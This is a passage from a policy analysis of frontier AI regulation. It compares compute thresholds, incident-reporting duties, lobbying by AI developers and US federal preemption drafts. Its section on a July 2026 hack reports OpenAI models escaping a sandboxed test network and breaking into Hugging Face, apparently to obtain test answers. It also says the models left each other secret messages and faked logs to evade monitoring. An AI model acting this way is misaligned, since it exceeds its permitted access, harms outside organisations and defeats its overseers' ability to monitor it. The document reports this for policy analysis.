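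The critics also want different things. France and Germany want relief for European companies, which any higher threshold would provide. The code's drafters want the duties to follow the frontier, which a single move to 10²⁶ would achieve only for a while. In the median forecast, 81 models would be above that line by the end of 2028, about half as many as above the present one. A threshold tied to the largest training run would keep up with the frontier, and a capability test would deal better with distillation, but either would take longer to design than a new number. The same internal note gave low priority to the Act's criteria for systemic risk, so the Commission doesn't seem to have been preparing a capability test as a quick replacement. But the disagreement can't fully explain why the threshold hasn't changed, because the Commission could have adopted 10²⁶ as an interim step.

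The Commission may be keeping the lower threshold by choice rather than because of lock-in. A provider whose model is above the threshold has to show that the model doesn't belong in the category, while the Commission has to make the case for including any model below it. A lower threshold therefore puts the burden on providers for more models, which helps a small office that can't test them all.

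Coordination with other jurisdictions is the least likely reason for the Commission's delay in raising the EU's threshold, because it favors raising it. The American laws already use 10²⁶, so a higher EU threshold would bring the two sides closer. The change would also loosen the EU's rule, and in theory a departure in that direction loses little of the benefit of coordination. A company above 10²⁶ would still need a framework in Europe, while companies between the two thresholds would no longer need one. If the Commission placed much value on matching the United States, it would probably have moved sooner.

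The American threshold may be a better test of lock-in between jurisdictions. If California's Department of Technology recommends a new threshold and the legislature adopts it, New York and Illinois will have to decide whether to follow. Until they do, a developer could be covered in one state and exempt in the others. Unlike the Commission, a legislature that wanted a new number but kept 10²⁶ to avoid this mismatch would be constrained by its neighbors' rules.

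## Duties to report critical safety incidents

California already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 1, 2027. The EU code sets its own deadlines for reporting serious incidents. In an emergency, a company needs to know whether it must report the event, how soon and to whom, and the answers depend on the jurisdiction.

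### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report the theft, alteration or unauthorized use of a frontier model's weights, or the loss of control of a model, only if death or bodily injury results. They must also report harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. Deception is the only incident they must report before anyone is harmed. The duty applies if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring and the behavior shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased, unless this happens during a test designed to elicit it.

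New York and Illinois use the same definition almost word for word. An earlier version of SB 53 was broader. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late amendments limited some categories to events that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. SB 53's whistleblower protections still use a wider definition, which includes stolen weights that lead to property damage. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects but doesn't expand what a company must report.

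The EU code covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. The theft of a model's weights counts even if nobody is hurt. A company must report an incident once it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model played a role, even an indirect one.

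A developer can't simply apply the stricter definition everywhere, because each is stricter about different events. If a model wiped a small company's servers, its developer would probably have to report the attack under the EU code but not in the three states. If a model hid its activity from its developer's monitors but did no harm, the three states might require a report, while under the EU code the event might be only a near miss, which doesn't require a report by itself.

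### Clocks and recipients

| Regime | The clock starts when the developer | Ordinary deadline | Recipient | First official summary due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Discovers the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | January 2027 |
| New York | Determines that it occurred, or has grounds for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2028 |
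| Illinois | Has grounds for a reasonable belief that it occurred | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | January 2029 |
| EU code | Becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | None in the code |

The EU code allows two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms. In all three states, a developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. None of the three laws contains a provision that this alert replaces the ordinary report.

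California's reporting deadline runs from "discovering" an incident, but the law doesn't define the word. A company might count from the day an engineer first suspects an incident or from the day investigators confirm it, which could be weeks later. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) leaves less room for delay, because its deadline runs from when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. The Illinois General Assembly's statute uses the same test. A summary by the software vendor Carahsoft gives the Illinois deadline as 72 hours from learning of the incident, which could mislead a company into waiting until it is certain.

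The required contents of the reports differ more between the EU and the US states than among the states. State reports need only give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use of the model. Reports under the EU code also cover the chain of events, the people harmed, the model's role and the company's response. The company must update its EU report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submit a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days.

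All three states exempt these reports from their public records laws, but officials may share them with other parts of government. The official summaries will contain only anonymized, aggregated information. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* contrasts this confidentiality with California's data-breach rules, which require hacked companies to disclose the breach.

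A large developer that failed to report one incident to any of the three states could be fined up to $3 million in total for first violations. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to $600 million, so it would have good reason to deal with the Commission first if it were short of time.

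### One theft under four regimes

Suppose a large frontier developer sells a model in all three states and in the EU. On March 1, 2027, it finds that thieves have copied the model's weights. Nobody has been hurt, so the developer owes the states no incident report, but under the EU code it must tell the AI Office by March 6.

On March 20, the thieves use the stolen model to take over robots in two warehouses, one in Chicago and one in Rotterdam, and a worker in each breaks an arm. At 9 a.m. on March 22, the developer receives logs that point to its model. Investigators confirm the link on April 1. The theft has now resulted in bodily injury, so it is a critical safety incident in all three states.

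| Deadline | Who must hear | Why |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 | EU AI Office | Five days from learning of the theft |
| March 23, 9 a.m. | Police or another suitable authority | 24 hours under the state laws, if people are still in imminent danger |
| March 25, 9 a.m. | New York's new office | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| March 25, 9 a.m. | Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
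| March 27 | EU AI Office | Five days from learning of the model's role in the cyberattack |
| April 6 or April 16 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from "discovery", counted from the logs or from the confirmation |

California may be the last jurisdiction to receive a report. The developer must also send the AI Office an update on the theft by April 3 if it hasn't resolved the incident by then.

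None of these filings legally replaces another. The first European report describes a theft that the states don't yet count as an incident, and a report to New York's office doesn't reach the two authorities in Illinois. But if the developer wrote one full account by the morning of March 25 and sent it to everyone who still needs a report, it would meet every remaining deadline for a first report except the emergency warning. The extra work would take a few days of staff time, although the people writing the account may also be trying to stop the attack.

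If the thieves had damaged only the warehouses, the company would probably still have to report the attack in Europe, but the three states would not require a report unless the damage passed $1 billion. Lawyers would have to analyze the event twice, under definitions that share few terms. The three states agree on what counts as an incident and differ mainly on how quickly companies must report it. They share little with the EU beyond the principle that companies should tell governments about serious incidents.

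New York's legislators don't seem to have worried about setting a different reporting deadline from California's. The bill sponsor's announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, lists the 72-hour deadline among the protections that go beyond California's. A company can meet both deadlines by following the shorter one, so New York gave up little by choosing its own. If coordination on incident reports were very valuable, we would expect New York to have been more reluctant to differ from California on such a simple number.

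### Accepting another government's report

California's equivalence clause could remove one source of duplicate filings. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and whose purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule and stop reporting to California, even if the federal rule doesn't require it to send the state a copy. If the federal standard later falls below California's, the office must revoke the designation.

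The clause also makes the federal rule enforceable under state law. Federal guidance is often voluntary, but a developer that chose to comply with California's law by following a federal guidance document would violate state law if it ignored the guidance.

New York's clause is similar, but a developer must send the state's office a copy of each federal report at the same time as the original. Illinois offers a larger benefit, because a developer that follows a qualifying federal rule is treated as complying with the whole Illinois act to the extent that it meets the federal standard. The state's agency must designate the rules that qualify. The test is also harder, because a federal rule must require comparable audits as well as match Illinois on reporting. The EU code's section on incident reporting has no such clause.

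Under these clauses, a jurisdiction loses less by diverging because companies don't have to report the same incident twice. In the earlier five-jurisdiction example, a jurisdiction lost 2 for every partner whose rule it stopped sharing. If the other four accepted reports made under its new rule, it would keep nearly all of that benefit. Congress could design a different reporting system, with its own forms and agency, and developers would need to use only the federal system in states that accepted it.

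But the benefit applies only if the federal rule is at least about as strict as the states' rules. The House proposal of November 2026 defines incidents more widely, so it would be easier to accept on that point than a narrower rule. A looser federal rule that left state laws standing would give companies a second set of reports to file. Federal drafters who want to spare companies that work therefore have a reason to keep the substance of the state rules. The clauses weaken lock-in to California's procedures but may help preserve its standards. They remain untested because the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in September 2026, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

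In ordinary cybersecurity, reporting rules have multiplied without such clauses. A US bank must notify its regulator of a serious computer incident within 36 hours, while a listed company must tell investors within four business days of deciding that an attack is material. In a 2022 law, Congress ordered another rule, with a 72-hour deadline, for companies that run critical infrastructure, and created a council to reconcile the federal requirements. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 such requirements already in force and recommended a common definition, timeline and form. Agencies had kept adding their own rules even though one attack could require several reports. Companies bore most of the cost, so it did little to stop a regulator that wanted a different deadline.

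The OECD has worked on a common format for AI incident reports before national rules multiply. In draft guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says that incident monitoring under the AI Act should align with the OECD's Common Reporting Framework "wherever possible". But the guidelines cover high-risk uses of AI, such as in medical devices, not the separate reporting duty for the most capable models. The Commission published a template for that duty in November 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* notes that its fields follow the EU code. A common format would let the warehouse company use the same form for every government, but its first report would still be due to the AI Office weeks before one was due to the states.

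### A hack that California did not count

California's reporting rule faced its first publicly disclosed large test in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off, inside a network that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. According to KQED, the models found a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetched software, moved through OpenAI's research network and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to their hacking test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

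The state had not required a report on the hack. At an August 10 hearing, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold," Mission Local reports. No one had died or been injured, and the damage was far from catastrophic. KQED also reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

That last reason is less convincing, because the exclusion covers only deception in a test designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an outside investigation. It found that the models had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 700 of the software agents running on OpenAI's models joined the attack. Faking logs looks like an attempt to evade the developer's monitoring, so the event might have qualified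 if it also showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The official had testified before these findings came out. In a later statement, the office said the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

Under the EU code, a company has five days to report a cyberattack involving its model. OpenAI signed the code, so it probably had to tell the AI Office about the hack, though the Commission couldn't enforce the duty until August 2. KQED reported that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

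New York and Illinois would probably have reached the same conclusion as California if their laws had been in force, because they copied its definition. This is a small example of the danger Romano saw in the Basel Accords, where a shared rule spread one mistake to everyone who used it. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also didn't cover incidents, disclosed later, in which models at Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. State Senator Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face hack.

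The gap should be easy to close, since a state that made serious cyberattacks reportable would be adding to the template, and companies could keep their existing procedures for everything else. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI said in August that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards". California may also influence other states without amending the law. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 have consequences across the United States and abroad. If the Office of Emergency Services explained when deception becomes reportable, officials in New York and Illinois would have guidance on nearly identical wording.

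There is little public evidence of enforcement. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model skilled at coding and hacking (Fortune, 2026). That complaint concerned SB 53's duty to follow a safety framework, not incident reporting. After the Hugging Face hack, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

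Developers and members of the public can file confidential reports through a portal linked from Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center page. The first official summary is due on January 1, 2027. If it shows that the office reviewed no incidents, legislators won't be able to tell from that alone whether companies had none to report or failed to report them.

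## What frontier developers lobby for

A developer that has already written a safety framework for California has good reason to want the next state to copy California's law. If a second law is coming anyway, persuading its drafters to copy California's saves the company most of the work of writing a second framework (95 days of staff time in the earlier example) and lets it use the same staff and tests for both states.

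Companies may also want their competitors to bear the same duties, but this gives them limited reason to support copying a law from one state to another. A copy of SB 53 in New York would add little to the costs of a rival with more than $500 million in revenue and a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, because that rival almost certainly does business in California, where SB 53 already applies. The motive is stronger when a company asks for a law to require something that it already does and its rivals don't. A company that prefers a copied law to a different one may still prefer no law at all.

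### Reverse federalism

OpenAI has turned this preference for copied laws into a plan, which Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, described in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. With Congress deadlocked, the company would persuade large states to pass matching laws. Lehane thought California and New York would regulate AI anyway, so OpenAI could influence only what kind of rules they chose. The plan followed the example of data privacy, where technology lobbyists had won nearly identical laws in many states while Congress passed none. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as giveaways to the industry, particularly because they prevented people from suing over violations.

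OpenAI had first asked California to accept other governments' rules. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Governor Newsom, Lehane (2025) proposed that the state treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already made such a federal commitment and announced it would sign the code, so the proposal would have required almost nothing new of it. SB 53 as enacted accepts only federal rules, and only for incident reporting.

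On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces and criticizes it provision by provision. The company calls its approach "reverse federalism" because the states develop common rules first and Congress then adopts them. Congress would start from the California, New York and Illinois texts. It would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, and require the most capable models to undergo CAISI's tests before release. Federal law would then preempt state laws that address "the same frontier safety risks", but states could still legislate on other matters, such as protecting children or the environment.

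Six weeks later, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, argued that states should meanwhile pass laws that "mirror one another", which could create a national standard without Congress. The laws should all include incident reporting, independent audits and a safety framework with published risk assessments. Lehane warned that further provisions risked "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws. Lehane also thought states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, who could do them better. That would rule out a state license that depended on the state's own tests, which is the most likely incompatible departure from shared rules.

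Audits are an odd item on a list meant to keep states aligned, since neither California nor New York requires them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, told Politico he would have expected OpenAI to push Illinois to drop its audit requirement to match the other two states. Instead, the company endorsed the bill with the audits included, so it evidently didn't value uniformity above everything else. It may have thought the audits would be cheap, or that opposing them would look bad. Lehane said relatively strong rules could help halt or reverse the public's growing opposition to AI.

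### Anthropic's conditions for preemption

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, though it too said it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws. In June 2026, eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic (2026) took a much more demanding position. It proposed its own federal framework and argued that states should keep their full authority to legislate unless Congress enacts a federal regime that "meets or exceeds" the strongest measures in that proposal.

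| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of the most capable models; no figure | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending a year |
| State laws that Congress would displace | Those on the same frontier safety risks | Only those on functions that Congress expressly takes over |
| Outside check | Yearly audit of compliance, plus periodic technical assessments | Regular independent review of the company's models and risk assessment |
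| Power to stop a release | None; a company may release its model if CAISI misses its deadline | Several options, including a ban on further releases until the company corrects a violation |

Most of what Anthropic proposes is not yet in any state law, so a state that adopted any of it would go beyond California, New York and, in most cases, Illinois. Each stronger state law would also increase the concessions needed for a federal deal. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which backed all three state laws, says in Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that safety advocates won't accept weak federal preemption and can bargain harder when stronger state laws are in force.

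Both companies keep the template and want to add to it. OpenAI would eventually bar states from setting frontier safety rules stricter than the common ones, while Anthropic would let states go further until Congress passes something at least as strong. The difference has narrowed somewhat since June. In September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that states should "raise the bar" until Congress acts and that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place". Anthropic would accept a bar on stricter state rules on some matters if the federal law were strict enough.

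Khan's main worry about OpenAI's plan is that Congress can cancel state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop the tests that are supposed to replace them. Anthropic's proposal doesn't fully avoid this problem, because its condition is met once Congress enacts a rigorous regime, which may be before that regime is working.

Neither proposal would clearly have covered the Hugging Face hack, which happened weeks later. OpenAI's blueprint called for reports of incidents involving deployed models, but the models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested. Anthropic's proposal would have counted the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, which California's SB 53 doesn't. It otherwise stayed close to SB 53's definition of an incident, so the hack would have been equally hard to classify under both.

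Anthropic has changed its position a great deal in a year. Its 2025 proposal required no security measures, and CSIS counted it among the two lightest in its comparison of nine texts. The 2026 version requires a security program and would let the government stop a release. It came four months after Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A company that is unwilling to pause while its competitors continue has a commercial reason, as well as a safety reason, to want a law that could make all of them pause.

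### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Less is publicly known about the other large developers' positions. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed all or part of the EU code, while Meta did not. CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done earlier. These agreements are voluntary, so they are weak evidence of which laws the companies would support.

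Politico reports that super PACs backed by Google and Meta spent $10.7 million on ten races for the California legislature. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Meta also funds its own super PACs, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that these aim to shape AI policy in Texas and California.

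xAI went to court. On April 9, 2026, it sued to block Colorado's AI Act, as Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, recounts. The US Justice Department joined the case against the state two weeks later, and within days a court had blocked the law. Colorado's legislators then advanced a bill to replace it with a narrower one. The Colorado act concerned discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring, so the case doesn't show that xAI objects to safety frameworks. It does show that a company can get rid of a state law it dislikes without persuading the state to copy another.

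Companies can also leave opposition to trade associations. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents of SB 53, while the state Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations opposed it unless it was amended. In Illinois, the association TechNet complained that a bill would require auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Requests from Anthropic and several other parties led to amendments that clarified who could be an auditor and delayed the bill's main duties to 2028.

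### Campaign money

Campaign spending is easier to count than influence over a bill's wording. The largest network of AI super PACs, Leading the Future, opposes stricter regulation of AI companies. It had raised more than $75 million by June 2026, some of it from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to WYSU (2026). Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* traces $50.1 million of the network's money to technology and AI corporations. Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger oversight and has its own super PACs.

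The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million on a single Democratic congressional primary in New York, where they fought over Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes the analysis by The Intercept that produced these figures. Bores lost in June. Brockman's money isn't OpenAI's, but it complicates the company's claim that it supported the RAISE Act, because he is its president and helped fund a campaign against the legislator who wrote it.

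Leading the Future changed its approach for the November elections. By October 26 it had spent only $7.4 million on general election races and still had $34 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the AI super PACs' new tactics to a backlash from voters of both parties. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans these PACs backed then lost. Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but it is Leading the Future's direct opponent, and candidates lose for many reasons.

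Broader totals are less useful because donors may want many things besides a particular AI law. The tracker Citation Needed counts more than $207 million in federal contributions from AI industry sources in this election cycle, including $42 million for Donald Trump and $23.8 million for a group that promotes cryptocurrency.

Lobbying governors has probably changed frontier AI law more than campaign spending has. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy* cites a CalMatters estimate that technology companies spent about $40 million on lobbying in California in 2025. Lehane told Politico that OpenAI had been especially successful in working through Newsom and Hochul, who worried that a very strict law would deprive their states of some of the gains from AI. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any company had an outsized role. Lehane has an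 interest in making OpenAI's lobbying look effective, as Newsom does in appearing independent of it.

### California's bills of 2026

OpenAI's requests to California became more ambitious after the Hugging Face hack. In August 2026, with the legislature in the last days of its session, it asked for an amendment to SB 53 that would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could breach another organization's security. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* described OpenAI as the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law, which it had not supported until after Newsom signed it.

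On September 9, OpenAI endorsed four other California bills, and all four became law that month. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organizations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, after which only registered auditors may audit companies' compliance with state AI law. Newsom signed SB 1119, on chatbots and children, on September 10 (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). AB 1864, which requires companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders, followed on September 30 (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026).

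This perfect record is weak evidence of OpenAI's influence, because the legislature had passed all four bills before the company endorsed them. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had earlier declined to back some of them and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in its models' capabilities. None of the four contains the monitoring duty that OpenAI requested in August.

The two audit bills matter most for the template, though neither requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. Legislators dropped an audit duty from SB 53 that would have begun in 2030. The register should exist a year before then, which would make the duty easier to restore. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because they would create auditing rules specific to California while national and international standards were still developing. TechNet had objected in Illinois that auditors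 had no established standards to follow. These objections are compatible if the industry wants national standards, but if legislators accepted both, a state could not require audits until someone else had written the standards.

### Whether the rules serve the companies

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that bind them to suit their own interests. OpenAI's critics accuse it of this in two ways. The first accusation is that it weakened the laws. Calvin told Politico that OpenAI had worked to weaken both of California's bills and had pressed Hochul to bring New York's law close to California's. The second is that OpenAI now wants strict laws because they will keep competitors out. The two accusations are hard to reconcile, because a law too weak to burden OpenAI is also unlikely to stop a rival.

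The evidence that industry lobbying weakens rules is stronger. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, links the removal of New York's audit requirement to heavy industry influence, though legislators may have dropped it because they doubted there were enough qualified auditors.

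The argument that strict rules protect OpenAI is mainly that smaller developers would struggle more with the cost of compliance. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, as saying that OpenAI's August request could create a "moat", because smaller developers would need staff, technology and review committees that OpenAI already has. Kimura added that the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI itself had argued in its 2025 letter that larger companies could bear compliance costs more easily.

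The compute and revenue thresholds in current laws spare most small developers these costs. Relative to revenue, the burden is heaviest for companies just above the revenue threshold. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be 1 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but only 0.025 percent for one earning $20 billion. Khan compares audits and tests to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches as it enters the frontier tier. A cost of 1 percent of revenue would rarely keep a company out, though mandatory monitoring of every training run could cost much more.

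Defenders can also point out that the companies have backed duties beyond their earlier practice, such as yearly audits. Transformer, however, takes the endorsements of the Illinois act as a sign that OpenAI and Anthropic don't expect it to be onerous. OpenAI's monitoring proposal can be read either way. The company says that its new safeguards required "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research. Since it has already built them, it would lose little from a law that required them and could gain if its rivals had to catch up. But OpenAI also wants developers to notify any organization that their models break into during testing, a duty that would have applied to its own conduct in July.

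Companies could also gain influence through the tests that a future federal law relies on. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with developers, partly from measurements that developers supply. Khan considers this a more durable source of influence than the statute, because whoever defines a benchmark helps decide what counts as dangerous. Khan would let companies contribute expertise but have CAISI publish its methods and keep the final say over them. Because there are only about five frontier developers to assess, Khan also suggests that the government might do better to run the assessments itself than to certify private firms to do so. To address the same problem, Anthropic would have agencies rate private evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, so that a company can't choose a lenient one.

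## The US federal retreat and the return of the design in Congress

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, hours after taking office. President Biden had signed it in October 2023, so the first federal duties for frontier developers lasted less than 15 months. Many of the leading developers are American, so if departing from a shared rule is costly anywhere, it should have been costly in the United States.

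### An order that was easy to drop

Biden's executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to provide information for national defense. A company training a model above the order's compute threshold had to report to the government its training plans, the security of the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it hadn't adopted the rule when Trump took office.

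Revoking the order caused little disruption because it had little in common with other governments' rules. It didn't require developers to publish a safety framework, and no other jurisdiction accepted a report to the US government in place of its own. After the revocation, developers had one less report to file and no new differences between jurisdictions' rules to deal with. Little work had gone into the reporting system, which was barely running. A president can also cancel an order with a signature, whereas repealing California's SB 53 would take a vote of the legislature, after companies and a state agency had organized their work around it. The revocation is therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to abandon a statute once it is in use.

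Some of the government's voluntary work continued. The US AI Safety Institute, which Biden's administration had set up to test models, became CAISI. California Insider reports that the Commerce Department's 2026 testing agreements build on those it made with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The order's compute threshold also survived in state law.

### Pressure on the states

The administration's allies in Congress also tried to stop the states from regulating AI. A moratorium in the 2025 budget bill would have kept states from enforcing laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but exempted laws that promote AI. Negotiators shortened it from ten years to five. The Senate still voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove it from the bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

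The lopsided vote is poor evidence that senators supported frontier safety rules. No state had enacted a frontier AI law yet, and the moratorium would have blocked laws on many other subjects, so senators had plenty of reasons to oppose it that were unrelated to frontier safety.

The administration then tried to limit state AI laws through funding and lawsuits. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, according to CSIS, recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award AI funding, and that the Federal Communications Commission check whether state rules interfered with the commission's work. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined restrictions on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", though the proposal would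 have left the states some authority, according to Biometric Update.

An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress has passed no frontier AI statute. The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI Act, but that act concerned discrimination. It is unconfirmed whether anyone has challenged one of the three frontier laws in court, or whether any agency has withheld money because of one.

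The threats didn't stop New York or Illinois from legislating. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in the same month as the December order, and Illinois enacted its law seven months later. Illinois wasn't locked into an existing frontier law when the threats began, so its legislators must have wanted one enough to accept the risk, or doubted that the administration would follow through.

### The White House tries testing

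The administration's attitude changed after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted its Mythos model. According to CSIS, the model's reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities led the White House to consider government review of the most capable systems before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe".

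The order Trump signed in June was much milder. It set up a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before release and told agencies to strengthen their cyber defenses, according to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) observes that it imposed no formal obligations on developers but accepted that the government might need some role in releasing powerful models.

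On June 12 the government issued an export control directive that cut off access to Mythos and Anthropic's newer Fable model for people who weren't US citizens. The government could evidently restrict a model without a frontier safety statute, but companies had no published standard for predicting when it would.

Alarm about Mythos had brought the executive branch back to frontier AI safety, but neither measure followed the frontier safety template, which relies on a developer's own public framework. In September IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the White House had described the voluntary review to a handful of companies without publishing the details. Advocacy groups asked for their release, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them.

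### The Great American AI Act

Congress took its design from the states. On June 4, days after Trump's order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. In "America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence," an article for Bloomberg Government, they wrote that many state efforts "reflect serious work" but that AI's risks cross state lines.

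The Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft's requirements for safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting closely track the state laws. As in California, developers would have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if lives were at risk. But the theft of a model's weights would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. The draft leaves out incidents in which a model deceives its developer, which all three states include.

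Its main addition was a new kind of auditor, the licensed independent verification organization. Within a year of enactment, and every six months after that, a large developer would need one to check its compliance and judge whether its safeguards were adequate. Illinois requires auditors only to check compliance. CAISI would license the verifiers, and its budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). A separate June draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a federal AI center by statute, so a later president couldn't abolish it by executive order.

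The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the national version. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the text does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. New York would lose its 72-hour reporting deadline and its ownership statements. California and Illinois would lose the requirement that developers give staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

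Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor on state legislation "into a federal ceiling". A federal floor would let New York keep its 72-hour deadline as long as it also met the national minimum, while a ceiling would make it accept 15 days until Congress changed the law or the three years ran out.

The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but thought Congress should pass a version with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Industry, civil society and labor groups all raised objections, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

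### The FRONTIER Act

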